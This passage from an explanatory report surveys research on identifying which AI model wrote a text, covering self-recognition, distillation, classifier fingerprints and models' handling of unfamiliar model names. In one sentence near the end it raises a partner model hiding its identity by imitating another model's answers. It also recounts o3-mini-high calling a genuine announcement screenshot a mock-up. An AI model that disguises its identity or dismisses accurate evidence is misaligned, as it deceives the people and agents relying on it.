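| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 225 | 270 | 97% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | 225 | 251 | 62% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 225 | 241 | 79% | 74% |
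| Mistral Large | 225 | 108 | 44% | 91% |

Sonnet 4.6 named Mistral, the least famous of the four, less than half as often as it should have, but was right nine times out of ten when it did. It seems to have recognised Mistral's style but required stronger evidence before choosing that name. Sonnet 4.6 identified 79% of Claude's own texts, which Dietrich takes as tentative evidence of self-recognition. That interpretation is hard to accept because the model identified even more of Gemini's texts, 97%.

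Examples have a similar effect on the simpler task of telling human from machine writing. In *AI Has an Eye for AI*, the blogger n8programs tested a series of models on 100 passages in 2026. GPT-4 was right 52% of the time, about chance, but reached 85% when given four human and four machine examples. Recent GPT and Claude models passed 90% with no examples. GPT-4 could probably distinguish the two kinds of text all along, but its training data included too little machine text for it to label them correctly. Pangram, which sells an AI-text detector, paid for the computing.

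Older models often responded to this uncertainty by giving nearly the same answer every time. *Can AI Recognize Its Own Reflection?* (Burger, Talley and Trotter, mid-2025) found that GPT-4 Turbo labelled 22 of 25 human-written computing texts as AI-generated, usually with a stated confidence of 90% or more.

### Whether models recognise their own writing

Bai and colleagues' negative result contradicts some earlier work, and *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026) still described the question as contested. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that GPT-4 could reliably tell its own news summaries from human ones, and that models better at recognising their own text preferred it more strongly. That same year, Davidson and colleagues found no consistent self-recognition. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their result as showing that the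 models just picked the answer they thought best.

*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) argues that these studies disagree largely because they set different tasks. Some showed a model two texts and asked which was its own, while others showed it one text and asked whether it had written it. The studies also differed in whether the other texts came from people or from other models.

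| Study | Texts shown | Other authors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues, 2024 | Pairs and single texts | People and models | GPT-4 reliably told its own text from human text |
| Laine and colleagues, 2024 | Pairs | People | Several models beat chance |
| Davidson and colleagues, 2024 | Pairs, single texts and multiple choice | Models | Models chose the best answer |
| Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025 | Pairs and single texts | People and models | Llama 3 8B Instruct succeeded with pairs, less well at equal lengths |
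| Bai and colleagues, 2025 | Single texts | Models | Close to chance |

The positive results come mostly from tests that use pairs of texts or human writing as the alternative. A pair lets the identifier compare two texts, and a model's writing differs more from a person's than from another model's.

St. Amand and colleagues ran both kinds of task on 21 models, using summaries, conversations, code and answers to safety questions. When shown pairs of texts, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked their own about 80% of the time or more in every domain. When shown single texts, most models scored close to chance, even though the researchers told them in the prompt that half the texts were theirs.

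Much of the success with pairs came from choosing the better text. St. Amand and colleagues measured quality with Elo scores from Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. Averaged over models and domains, their results for pairs fit roughly

accuracy = 0.60 + 0.15 × (identifier's Elo − rival's Elo) / 100.

An identifier would pick its own text 60% of the time against an equally strong rival, but only 45% of the time against a rival 100 points stronger, because it more often claims the stronger rival's text. The same calculation for single texts gives 54% against an equally strong rival.

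Individual models differ considerably from these averages. Against equal rivals, Qwen 3.0 80B's fitted accuracy was 78% with pairs but 51% with single texts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's dropped from 75% to 51%. Claude Opus 4.1 was the best at judging single texts, at 62%.

Some self-recognition therefore seems to remain after allowing for quality, though less than the raw scores suggest. But Elo measures how much people like a model in general, so one of two equally rated models may still write better summaries. St. Amand and colleagues also did not control for length, which explained most of the apparent self-recognition in Barkhordar and Thapa's experiment with code.

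Models may also contain information about authorship that doesn't reach their answers. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, studied three small open models, which were right only 39–49% of the time on average when they judged single texts. For each text, the researchers took the vector h, the list of numbers that the model's last layer produces just before it answers. They used labelled texts to find the main directions of these vectors for the model's own writing (Vₛ) and for other writing (Vₒ), and counted a new text as the model's own if

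‖Vₛᵀh‖ > ‖Vₒᵀh‖.

They then changed the vector to make the model give the corresponding answer, which raised average accuracy to between 66% and 88%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 99.5% when the alternative was human text but 65.7% when it was Llama's. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models distinguish their own text internally but fail to express it. A more cautious reading is that the vectors differ depending on who wrote the text and the researchers trained a classifier on that difference. The model may never treat the difference as a sign of authorship.

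Better evidence that models react to their own writing comes from G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*. They measured entropy, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of each possible token. If the model is certain, H is 0. If two tokens are equally likely, H is about 0.69. Five models from different developers answered the same 20 prompts and then read one another's answers. Each had lower entropy on its own answers than on anyone else's. The effect was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1–0.4 at about 70 billion. Llama 3.1 70B did not show it before its developer trained it to be an assistant.

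G. and Lindsey trace part of this to surprise. A model's own text consists of words it would have predicted, and a run of unsurprising words makes it more confident about the next one. This signal doesn't depend on the cutoff, because a model's weights determine which words it predicts even if it wasn't trained on its own writing. The signal can't identify another new model, whose text is only more or less surprising. Confidence about the next word also doesn't identify the author. G. and Lindsey found that models can report when somebody else has written the start of their reply, but that they use a different mechanism to do it.

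### Default names and borrowed styles

Some models still strongly favoured famous names in late 2026. In Desai and colleagues' test, which gave identifiers no list of candidates, results depended heavily on both the identifier and the lab that made the target.

| Identifier | Right lab, for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google texts | Right lab, for eight other labs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% |
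| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% |

GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash mostly answered OpenAI or Anthropic, regardless of the text. The other three models could tell the large labs apart, even when the target was new. Desai and colleagues report that Opus 5.5 did as well on GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, both released after it, as on the three labs' other models. A model's fame therefore seems to matter more for naming its lab than whether it came out before the identifier's cutoff.

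The target model's age matters much more for identifying the exact version. Opus 5.5 named the exact model for about half the texts by three models from before mid-2025, and for none of the texts by 24 models from 2026. Fable 5.2 did so for one of 1,792 texts by the 2026 models. One of these models, Kimi K2.5, came out in January 2026, five months before Fable 5.2's cutoff. As with Llama 3.1 in Choi and colleagues' test, release before the cutoff did not ensure that a model could be identified.

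When an identifier wrongly answers "Claude", it has probably either failed to recognise the style and fallen back on a famous name, or been given text that resembles Claude's because the model that wrote it was trained on Claude's output. This kind of training is called distillation, and it is a cheap way to copy another model's abilities. Anthropic has accused several Chinese labs, including Moonshot (which makes Kimi) and Zhipu (which makes GLM), of distilling Claude on a large scale. Elon Musk has testified that xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

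Desai and colleagues tried to separate the two reasons by examining which features the identifiers mentioned in their explanations. For most open models whose texts were credited to Claude, the explanations listed few of the features that set Claude apart, which suggests that the identifiers named Claude by default. But the three strongest identifiers credited at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude, and their explanations mentioned the same dry wit as they did for Claude's own texts. Opus 5.5's explanations also mentioned that the texts returned to their opening at the end, as Claude's often do.

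Fable 5.2 had correctly credited 93% of Kimi K2.5's texts and 77% of Kimi K2.6's to Moonshot, so it could recognise that lab's earlier style. It may still have failed on Kimi K3 only because K3 was too new. Desai and colleagues therefore also compared the texts statistically, a method that doesn't depend on any identifier's training data, and found the same shift towards Claude. Distillation would explain this well, though similar texts alone can't prove it. If distillation is the cause, an identifier that answers "Claude" has correctly detected the source of the style, even though it names the wrong lab.

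Some models use other models' names as well as their styles. In a 2026 survey, 190 models answered eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", in eight languages, without instructions on what to call themselves. About 60% gave another model's name at least once. The median model did so in under 1% of its answers, but the rate across all answers was about 8%, so a minority of models produced most of the errors. ChatGPT and Claude were the most common wrong names. When Kimi K2 or K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude at least 95% of the time.

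When a model calls itself by another model's name, that is poor evidence that it was distilled from the other model. Some Claude models call themselves Qwen or DeepSeek when asked in Chinese, and it seems unlikely that Anthropic trained them to imitate either. They may have picked up the names from Chinese web pages that contain chatbot answers. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) also points to web data as a source of confusion about identity, and reports that later training to follow instructions greatly reduced this confusion. Microsoft openly used GPT output to develop Phi-4, but the model did not have the highest score on that paper's test for identity slips.

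A model can therefore learn from another without calling itself by that model's name, or use the name and still have a recognisable style of its own. Kimi K2.5 sometimes introduces itself as Claude, but Fable 5.2 almost always attributed Kimi's writing to its developer, Moonshot.

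## How trained classifiers identify models, and what they need for a new one

When a language model attributes a text to the wrong author, either the text contains no clues to who wrote it or the model failed to use the clues. Researchers can find out which by training a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones. If the classifier reliably identifies the author, the text does contain clues.

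Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, sent the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3. They collected 11,000 responses from each model, trained a classifier on 10,000 from each and tested it on the rest. The classifier named the right model 97.1% of the time, against 20% by chance. A lack of evidence in the text is therefore unlikely to explain why language models score near chance when asked directly.

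Classifiers identify models mostly by word choice. When Sun and colleagues removed punctuation and formatting and put the remaining words in random order, a classifier's accuracy was still 88.9%. Shuffling the letters as well cut it to 39.1%. GPT-4o often wrote "certainly" and "overall", while Claude preferred "according to" and "based on". Formatting also helps. A classifier that saw only formatting such as headings, lists and bold type, with all other text replaced by "xxx", was right 73.1% of the time. Choi and colleagues' instruction to ignore formatting therefore excluded a strong clue.

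Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. Classification accuracy was 59.8% on four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, compared with 25% for random guessing.

A model trained on another model's output can pick up that model's fingerprint. After Sun and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. When they trained one copy of a Qwen model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. A new model's fingerprint can therefore resemble that of another company's model from the start, as Kimi K3's apparently resembled Claude's.

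### Paraphrased text and closely related models

People and programs often edit a text before anyone tries to identify its author. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the fingerprint survives editing. They gave 799 open-ended prompts to eight models, each from a different family, and trained a simple classifier on the structure, grammar, wording and meaning of the answers. They then altered the texts in several ways. In the table, "stripped" means that they removed the opening and closing words, formatting, capitals and punctuation.

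| Text | Accuracy (chance is 12.5%) |
|---|---|
| As written | 81.4% |
| Fully paraphrased | 71.9% |
| Stripped | 67.0% |
| Paraphrased, then stripped | 55.9% |

Even on the unaltered texts, accuracy was lower than in Sun and colleagues' experiment. The classifier had more models to choose from and only about 640 training texts per model, compared with 10,000 in theirs.

Sun and colleagues also found that classifiers can identify which model wrote a text after it has been rewritten. When they trained a new classifier on each kind of rewritten text, accuracy was 91.4% on paraphrases, 91.8% on Chinese translations and 58.1% on one-paragraph summaries. A classifier trained only on original texts may be unable to use the evidence that remains in a paraphrase. In *When New Generators Arrive*, Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran a paraphrasing program on texts by five models, and their classifier's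 accuracy dropped from 89.6% to 26.4%. Adding some paraphrases to the initial training data, about 12%, raised it to 60.4%.

The kind of task can affect a classifier's accuracy more than paraphrasing does. When Modarres and colleagues tested their classifier on prompts it had not trained on, it identified the correct model for 95.3% of arguments and pieces of advice. Its accuracy was only 35.9% for rewritten texts and 39.4% for texts that combined several sources, since these tasks leave a model less freedom in what to write. *Beyond Via* (2026) reports about 60% accuracy in choosing among four model families for scientific abstracts that models had polished. An agent that summarises documents or revises drafts produces similarly constrained text.

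Modarres and colleagues then compared pairs of related models, where chance is 50%. Accuracy on six pairs of Llama models ranged from 61% for two sizes of Llama 3.1 to 72% for Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick. They also compared three small models with the larger models they were distilled from, and accuracy was 75% for a Llama pair, 78% for a Gemma pair and 99.6% for a Mistral pair. Knowing which model a new one descends from is therefore a poor guide to how closely the two models' writing will match.

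### Identifying a model from forty one-word answers

Someone who can question a model can identify it from short answers. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identifies models from their answers to requests such as "Name a smell. Reply with one word only." Most models give the same few answers, so the useful evidence comes from unusual answers, which a model tends to repeat. For example, a model that answers "petrichor" (the smell of rain on dry ground) when most others answer "lavender" tends to do so again.

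The method starts with a profile of each model. Parikh put 96 questions to 94 models, eight times each, and counted how often each model gave each answer. To test the method, he set aside two of the eight answers and built the profiles from the other six. Each candidate model m then gets a score for a set of new answers:

score(m) = Σ ln [ (n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1 × V) ].

For each new answer, n is the number of times model m gave the same answer in its profile, and N is the total number of answers to that question in the profile. V is the number of different answers to the question across all models, plus one. The added 0.1 prevents a single unfamiliar answer from ruling a model out. The classifier picks the candidate with the highest score.

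Suppose V is 20, and model A answered "petrichor" five times and "lavender" once, while model B answered "lavender" all six times. If the unknown model answers "petrichor", the fraction is 5.1/8 for A and 0.1/8 for B, so the answer is 51 times as likely to have come from A as from B. If it answers "lavender", the fractions are 1.1/8 and 6.1/8, so the answer is only about 5.5 times as likely to have come from B as from A. "Lavender" would also fit most of the other 92 models.

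One answer to each of 40 randomly chosen questions identified the exact model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% by chance. Accuracy was 28.1% with five questions and 98.4% with all 96, where every error was a different model from the right family. Rare answers add a good deal of accuracy. On a slightly smaller set of questions, a method that used only each model's most common answers scored 76%, compared with 92% for the full counts. Parikh also queried ten of the models through a second hosting company, under code names, and identified all ten from their profiles.

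To add a new model, Parikh samples its answers once and counts them, without retraining anything. A full profile takes 768 one-word answers. In a related test, 36,918 such requests to open models cost $7.20. At that rate a profile costs about 15 cents, but it would cost more for models with higher prices. The paper appeared in the month Claude Haiku 5.5 was released, and Parikh had already sampled that model by then.

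Classifiers can also identify models from lists of numbers. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *One Sequence Is Enough*, asked 51 models to write 294 integers between 1 and 355 on instinct. Models have habits in which numbers they choose and in what they write after a given number. A classifier that used both identified the model 92.7% of the time from one sequence and 97.1% of the time from four.

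### What a classifier does with a model it has no label for

All these results come from closed-set attribution, in which the classifier must choose from a fixed list of known sources. In open-set attribution, it can also label a text as coming from a source not on the list. Until someone adds a newly released model to the list, a closed-set classifier will attribute its text to whichever known model fits best.

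Take a classifier that knows only Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and give it a text by Claude Haiku 5.5. A typical classifier computes a score s for each known model and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

If the scores are 2.0 for Opus, 0.5 for Astra and 0 for Gemini, the probabilities are 74%, 16% and 10%. The classifier outputs "Claude Opus 5.5", which is the wrong model but the right family.

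If the classifier gets a text by a new company's model that writes like none of the three, the scores might be much lower, say −3.0, −4.5 and −5.0. The probabilities would be exactly the same, because they depend only on the differences between scores. The classifier would again label the text "Claude Opus 5.5" with 74% confidence, and this time even the family would be wrong. A high probability means the text fits one known model better than the others, but it may not fit that model well.

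Sun and colleagues did this with six real models, leaving out one at a time, training a classifier on the other five and giving it the missing model's responses. With Grok left out, the classifier attributed 82.8% of its responses to ChatGPT. This is consistent with Musk's testimony that xAI partly distilled OpenAI's models, but most of Claude's and Gemini's responses were also attributed to ChatGPT when those models were left out. Most of DeepSeek's (76.0%) were attributed to Microsoft's Phi-4. A classifier with no label for a model can thus favour a famous name much as a language model does, even though it was given no information about how famous the models are.

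A model's closest match among known models can sometimes suggest a common origin, though it does not prove one. Writer, an American company, sells Palmyra X5 as its own model and has not named a base model for it. Parikh found that Palmyra X5's one-word answers were closest to those of Qwen3 235B, by an average factor of about ten per question over the next candidate. Palmyra X5 was also the closest match for Qwen3 235B.

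A classifier can also reject a text if the highest probability it gives any model falls below a threshold. In the example above, a threshold of 80% would correctly reject both new models, but also every text by a known model that scored under 80%. *MultiGhostBench* (Greco, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested this trade-off on 928 machine-written books in six languages. The researchers trained classifiers on four of five models, set a threshold, and checked whether the classifiers rejected books by the fifth. Unseen models generally lowered scores more than unseen genres did, though the best classifiers still did well when they had many training books. More training data made one neural classifier worse at handling unseen models in English, Italian and Chinese. Greco and colleagues suggest it became overconfident and assigned the unseen models' books to models it was trained on.

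In *Who Wrote the Book?*, Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on English books by ten models. Strong existing methods scored up to 70% lower on unseen models, and up to 90% lower when they had only a few training books per model.

Work on image generators suggests that new models are hardest to reject as unknown when they are closely related to known ones. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) trained a classifier on 17 generators and tested it on ten others. Given a random image from a known generator and one from an unknown generator, the classifier was more confident about the known one roughly 90% of the time. It was worst at rejecting modified versions of generators it had trained on, and much better at rejecting generators of separate origin. After training on Midjourney 7, it also accepted Midjourney 6 images as the work of a known generator. If text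 behaves the same way, a classifier will tend to mistake a new Claude model for an older one, which still gets the family right, but will have a better chance of noticing a model from an unfamiliar company.

Questioning the model may make rejection easier. Parikh did not test rejection but cites FLIPS, a method that prompts models for random sequences of two symbols. FLIPS identified 96% of 237 model configurations in a closed set and 90% in an open set.

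### Adding a new model to the list

A classifier can reject a text as unfamiliar without identifying the model that wrote it. To identify a new model, it needs labelled samples of that model's output. Retraining from scratch whenever a model comes out is slow and requires all the old data, while training only on the new model's data tends to make the classifier worse at identifying the earlier ones.

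Sun, Liao and colleagues avoid both problems with a method called RidgeFT. They train a text encoder, which turns a text into a list of numbers, on an initial set of authors and then stop changing it. A fixed transformation of the encoder's output gives a vector z for each text. For each author c, the method stores two sums over that author's texts, A_c = Σ z zᵀ and q_c = Σ z, and computes the classifier's weights as

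W = (Σ w_c A_c + λI)⁻¹ B,

where column c of B is w_c q_c. The factor w_c stops authors with many texts from dominating, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable. A new model adds one term to the sum and one column to B, so the old texts are no longer necessary. The update took seconds, while retraining on everything took about 50 minutes.

After the method had learned five authors (human writers counted as one) and then added a sixth, the average F1 was 0.90 for the original five and 0.80 for the sixth. The method didn't need many texts from the new model. In one test, overall F1 stayed between 0.908 and 0.919 as the researchers cut the new model's training texts to 5% of the full set. That 5% would be nearly 800 texts if all six authors had about the same number.

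The method worked less well on newer models. The researchers trained one encoder on text from humans and three models from 2023, then added four later models in order of release. The F1 score for each model when it was added was 0.94 for Mixtral, 0.78 for Moonshot's first model, 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.70 for Llama 3.1, which came out in July 2024. Some of this decline comes from having more possible sources to confuse, and the later data also mixed different kinds of text. But the encoder learned which features of a text to measure from older models, so even with labelled samples of newer models, it may not measure the features that distinguish them. Sun, Liao and colleagues suggest retraining it from time to time.

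A classifier can sometimes recognise the family of a new model without any samples from it. *OpenTuringBench* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2025) trained a classifier on news articles by people and by seven small open models. When the Llama and Qwen articles in the test were replaced with articles by larger versions, with about 70 billion parameters, the classifier's F1 score fell only from 0.997 to 0.995. A rival classifier's score fell from 0.997 to 0.742 on the same test, so recognition depends on the method as well as the family. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama models of different sizes used parts of speech in nearly the same proportions, whereas models from the BigScience project differed markedly from one another.

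These tests involve a new model size, which is easier to handle than a new generation. Modarres and colleagues often found it easier to tell apart Llama models from different generations than different sizes within one generation. Classifiers transfer less well between families. Even on the simpler task of separating machine text from human text, McGovern and colleagues' classifier missed far more machine text when it came from an unseen model, but not when it was on an unfamiliar subject.

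Recognising a new model by name therefore takes reference samples of its output. The number needed depends on the method and the kind of sample. In one method, Shetty and colleagues use a small language model to rank each word of a book by how predictable it was, then count how often a word of one rank follows a word of another. The resulting grid of counts is the book's fingerprint, and they attribute an unknown book to the model with the most similar fingerprint.

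| Method | Reference samples per model | To add a model |
|---|---|---|
| Parikh | 8 one-word answers to each of 96 questions | Count its answers |
| Shetty and colleagues | 3–5 books in the smaller of two settings | Compute a fingerprint for each book |
| Sun, Liao and colleagues | Hundreds to thousands of texts | Solve one equation again |
| Meng and colleagues | About 70 number sequences on average | Retrain the classifier |
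| Sun and colleagues | 10,000 responses | Retrain the classifier |

A language model can use such samples as well, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did with ten labelled examples per model in Dietrich's experiment.

### Reading a message and questioning a partner

An agent trying to identify its partner may have only a few lines about a spreadsheet to work with. Modarres and colleagues tested short extracts from texts they had paraphrased and stripped. With 50-word extracts, accuracy was about 22% for those from the beginning or middle of a text and 27% for those from the end, compared with 12.5% by chance. Accuracy was higher for extracts from the original texts.

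An agent that can question its partner can choose prompts on which models differ most. Using two answers per question, Parikh identified 81% of models with ten questions chosen this way, compared with 67.5% with ten random ones. In Choi and colleagues' conversation test, identifiers could ask for a bird or a dessert, but they had no profiles to compare the answers with.

A working agent also has instructions from its deployer, which can change its answers. Adding "You are a helpful assistant" lowered the accuracy of Parikh's method by 6 to 9 percentage points, and giving the model a name and a friendly persona lowered it by 9 to 16. Real instructions are often much longer. A partner could also try to hide its identity by learning the questions and imitating another model's answers, which Parikh did not test.

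Questioning the partner isn't enough if it may be a model released last week, because there may be no profile of that model yet. An agent that can access the new model under the model's own name can build a profile by asking it the same questions. It can also give one prompt to every candidate and compare the replies. Modarres and colleagues represented the meaning of each reply as a vector and subtracted the average of all eight models' replies to the same prompt, leaving what was distinctive about each model. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to 83.8%. For a classifier trained on English and tested on Chinese, it rose from 40% to 59%.

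The reference samples must also come from the right model. Parikh tested 96 services that each offered a named open model, and 92 matched the name. One that offered Llama 4 Maverick gave answers typical of Google's Gemma 4, called itself Gemma in two of three replies, and charged for exactly as many tokens as Gemma would have used. The provider replied that it was serving Llama 4 Maverick. An agent that collected its Maverick samples there would probably have mislabelled Gemma's fingerprint as Maverick's.

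## What models say about names and dates they have never seen

Agents often state their names, so their partners don't have to identify them by style. But the name may belong to a model released after the partner's training data ends, and without a search tool the partner can't look it up. The partner may say it doesn't know the name, guess from the name's parts, confuse the new model with an older one, or deny that the new model exists.

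### Responses to an unfamiliar name

The clearest examples of models admitting ignorance concern economic facts. Qian and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 231 figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions from after its knowledge cutoff. When allowed to answer that it did not know, GPT-5 did so almost every time. Each question contained a date that GPT-5 could compare with its cutoff. A name such as Claude Haiku 5.5 contains no date, so it gives a model less indication that the release came after its cutoff.

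A model that guesses from the parts of a name, as GLM-4.5 did with the "flash" in Gemini 2.5 Flash, usually gets the family right, but version numbers can mislead it. xAI's *Models*, a documentation page from August 2026, lists both Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5. In most software, version 4.20 would come long after 4.5, but xAI numbers its models like decimals, so Grok 4.5 is newer.

Names of new model lines are even harder to interpret. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 belongs to a tier above Opus and shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5. Fable has extra safety measures that Mythos lacks, and only approved organisations can use Mythos. A model that had read only about Haiku, Sonnet and Opus could not infer any of this from the two names.

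The best example of confusion with an older model is an anecdote about a model's own name. On a forum for users of the coding tool Cursor, condor (2025) reported that Claude 4 misidentified itself as Claude 3.5 in about 30% of cases. The poster attributes this to training data that mentioned Claude 3.5 but not Claude 4. The post doesn't give the number of trials, so the percentage is only a rough guide.

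Another anecdote comes from *O3-mini-high think 4o doesnt exist*, a post on OpenAI's community forum. A user describes asking o3-mini-high which model would suit some mathematics. It answered that GPT-4o was not an official name and probably came from a third-party app that had relabelled GPT-4, although OpenAI had released GPT-4o about eight months before o3-mini. When the user showed it a screenshot of OpenAI's announcement, it suggested that the image was a mock-up.

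That answer began with a sensible guess, since GPT-4o does belong to the GPT-4 generation. The mistake was to treat the unfamiliar "o" as evidence of a fake. An agent that reasons like this may also reject accurate documentation about its partner, which does more harm than having no documentation.

### Why models deny that newer models exist

Training data contains less text about the period just before the cutoff, so a model may fail to recognise even a name that appears in the data. The data may also include many older texts that contradict the newer ones. For example, Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was president and had taken office on January 20, 2025. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) explains that the model would otherwise have denied this, because of its cutoff and because its training data covered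 Trump's false claims to have won the 2020 election.

The cutoff can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic says Opus 4.6's training data ends in August 2025, seven months after the inauguration. Older text may have outweighed the few months of newer text, or Anthropic may have kept the line from an earlier model's instructions after it was no longer needed. Anthropic removed the line for Opus 4.7, whose training data runs to January 2026.

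GPT-5's statement that GPT-5 was not out yet may have a similar cause. People speculated about the model for more than two years before its release, so its training data probably contained many statements that it did not exist.

A model also needs some idea of today's date to judge whether it could have missed a release. Without a date in its prompt, it has to estimate the date from its training. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* finds that after training on example answers, models place the present within a year of their training cutoff. For a model already in use for a year, that estimate is out of date.

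A wrong date can make denial a reasonable conclusion. Let r be the share of model names in conversation that are real, and u the share of real names that the model expects not to know. If every invented name is unfamiliar, then

P(real | unfamiliar) = r × u / (r × u + 1 − r).

The same unfamiliar name can look like a probable fake or a probable new release, depending only on the date the model assumes. Suppose 90% of the names a model is asked about are real, and it recognises none of the fake ones. If it assumes that no time has passed since its training cutoff, it might expect to recognise all but 5% of the real names. An unfamiliar name would then have a 31% chance of being real (0.045/0.145). If it allowed for a year of new releases and expected not to recognise 60% of the real names, the chance would be 84% (0.54/0.64). These percentages are invented, and a language model may never make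 such a calculation.

### What models know and what they claim to know

How a model responds to an unfamiliar name also depends on how well it can judge its own knowledge. Qian and colleagues tested this ability with FinDendro, a benchmark from October 2026. They were concerned that researchers ask models to "predict" past market events, a test that means little if the model already knows what happened.

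FinDendro contains 2,226 American economic facts from 1999 to 2026. They cover twelve monthly series such as inflation and unemployment, share prices at 50 large companies, and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. In one type of question, the model chooses the correct value from four candidates, or from three outcomes for a rate decision. Another type lists each candidate twice, once with a statement that the model knows the value and once with a statement that it is guessing, so the model's choice also shows whether it claims to know the answer.

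When measuring knowledge, Qian and colleagues excluded the 47% of numerical questions that a model could answer correctly by repeating the previous month's figure. The Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78% of the months, so the researchers gave rises, cuts and unchanged rates equal weight to keep a model from scoring well by always answering "unchanged". The remaining 1,340 facts had a chance level of about 27%.

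GPT-5 answered 76% of these correctly but claimed to know only 38%. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-4o also claimed to know a smaller share than they answered correctly, and Qian and colleagues conclude that most frontier models understate their knowledge. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the accuracy figures cover only the 1,340 selected facts, while the claims cover all 2,226. Accuracy also includes lucky guesses, which a model should not claim to know.

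The paper's breakdown by period is detailed enough to recalculate the claims for the 1,340 facts alone. Removing lucky guesses takes the standard correction,

share known = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance),

which for GPT-5 gives (0.76 − 0.27)/0.73, or 67%.

| Model | Correct | Known, corrected for guessing | Claims to know, same facts | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it disclaims |
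|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 67% | 45% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 37% | 36% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 32% | 29% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 22% | 52% | 58% | 29% |

On these figures, only GPT-5 clearly understates its knowledge. DeepSeek V3.2 claims to know roughly the right number of facts but often the wrong ones, since it is correct on almost half of those it says it doesn't know. GPT-4o's claims match the facts it gets right much more closely. Llama claims to know more than twice as many facts as it does. Two small Qwen models claimed to know roughly 70% of the facts, though their accuracy was only about ten points above chance.

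On share prices, GPT-5 was right 59% of the time but claimed knowledge only 5% of the time. Even this gap may partly reflect the meaning of "know". GPT-5 said it didn't know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then chose the correct value, $55.51. The candidate values were about one typical monthly change apart, so a model could often pick the right one from a rough memory and still be correct to say that it didn't know the exact price. For rate decisions, which involve no precise figure, none of the four models claimed knowledge much less often than it answered correctly.

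Asking a model for its cutoff doesn't solve the problem, because a model can give the right date without using it to limit what it claims to know. GPT-4o and Llama gave the same cutoff dates as their developers, and GPT-5's was one month late. All three were far more accurate about their cutoffs than GPT-OSS-120B. Yet Llama kept claiming to know facts for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen close to chance.

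None of the questions was about AI models, and a multiple-choice test makes it unusually easy to admit ignorance. If the pattern carries over to questions about AI models, Llama's description of an unfamiliar partner would deserve little trust, however confident it sounded, and GPT-5 might say it didn't know a partner it knew something about.

### What developers tell their models

Developers can correct some of these errors in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. In the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives the end of June 2026 as the model's reliable cutoff and supplies the current date. Anthropic tells Claude to answer as a well-informed person from June 2026 would if they were talking to someone on the current date. Claude should neither confirm nor deny claims about later events that it can't check, and should recommend a web search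 where its information may be out of date.

Under this advice, Claude should not deny that a model exists when it doesn't recognise the name. The prompt for Fable 5, published in June, already contained the advice. The 5.1 prompt also covers guesses, instructing Claude to point out names and facts it can't verify and to admit it doesn't know when it has no real basis for an answer.

Anthropic also puts newer facts into its prompts. In the Fable 5 prompt, it lists its latest models and explains that users can switch models during a conversation, so earlier messages that give a different Claude model or cutoff may be accurate. The prompt does not list any other company's models, so Claude has only the general advice for a new GPT or Gemini model.

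Anthropic seems to have decided that general advice was not enough for some events. Willison (2026) quotes a notice in Claude Opus 5's prompt about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both released on June 9, 2026. Anthropic suspended access to them three days later to comply with American export controls and restored it on July 1. The notice states that these events happened after Opus 5's training data ended and instructs the model not to deny the suspension. Without the notice, Opus 5 might have rejected a true but unlikely-sounding account of related models.

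These prompts apply in Anthropic's own chat products. A company that builds an agent on Claude through the API writes its own instructions, and may leave out the date, the cutoff or both. The anecdotes about models that weren't given this information are therefore more relevant to agents than to ordinary chatbots.

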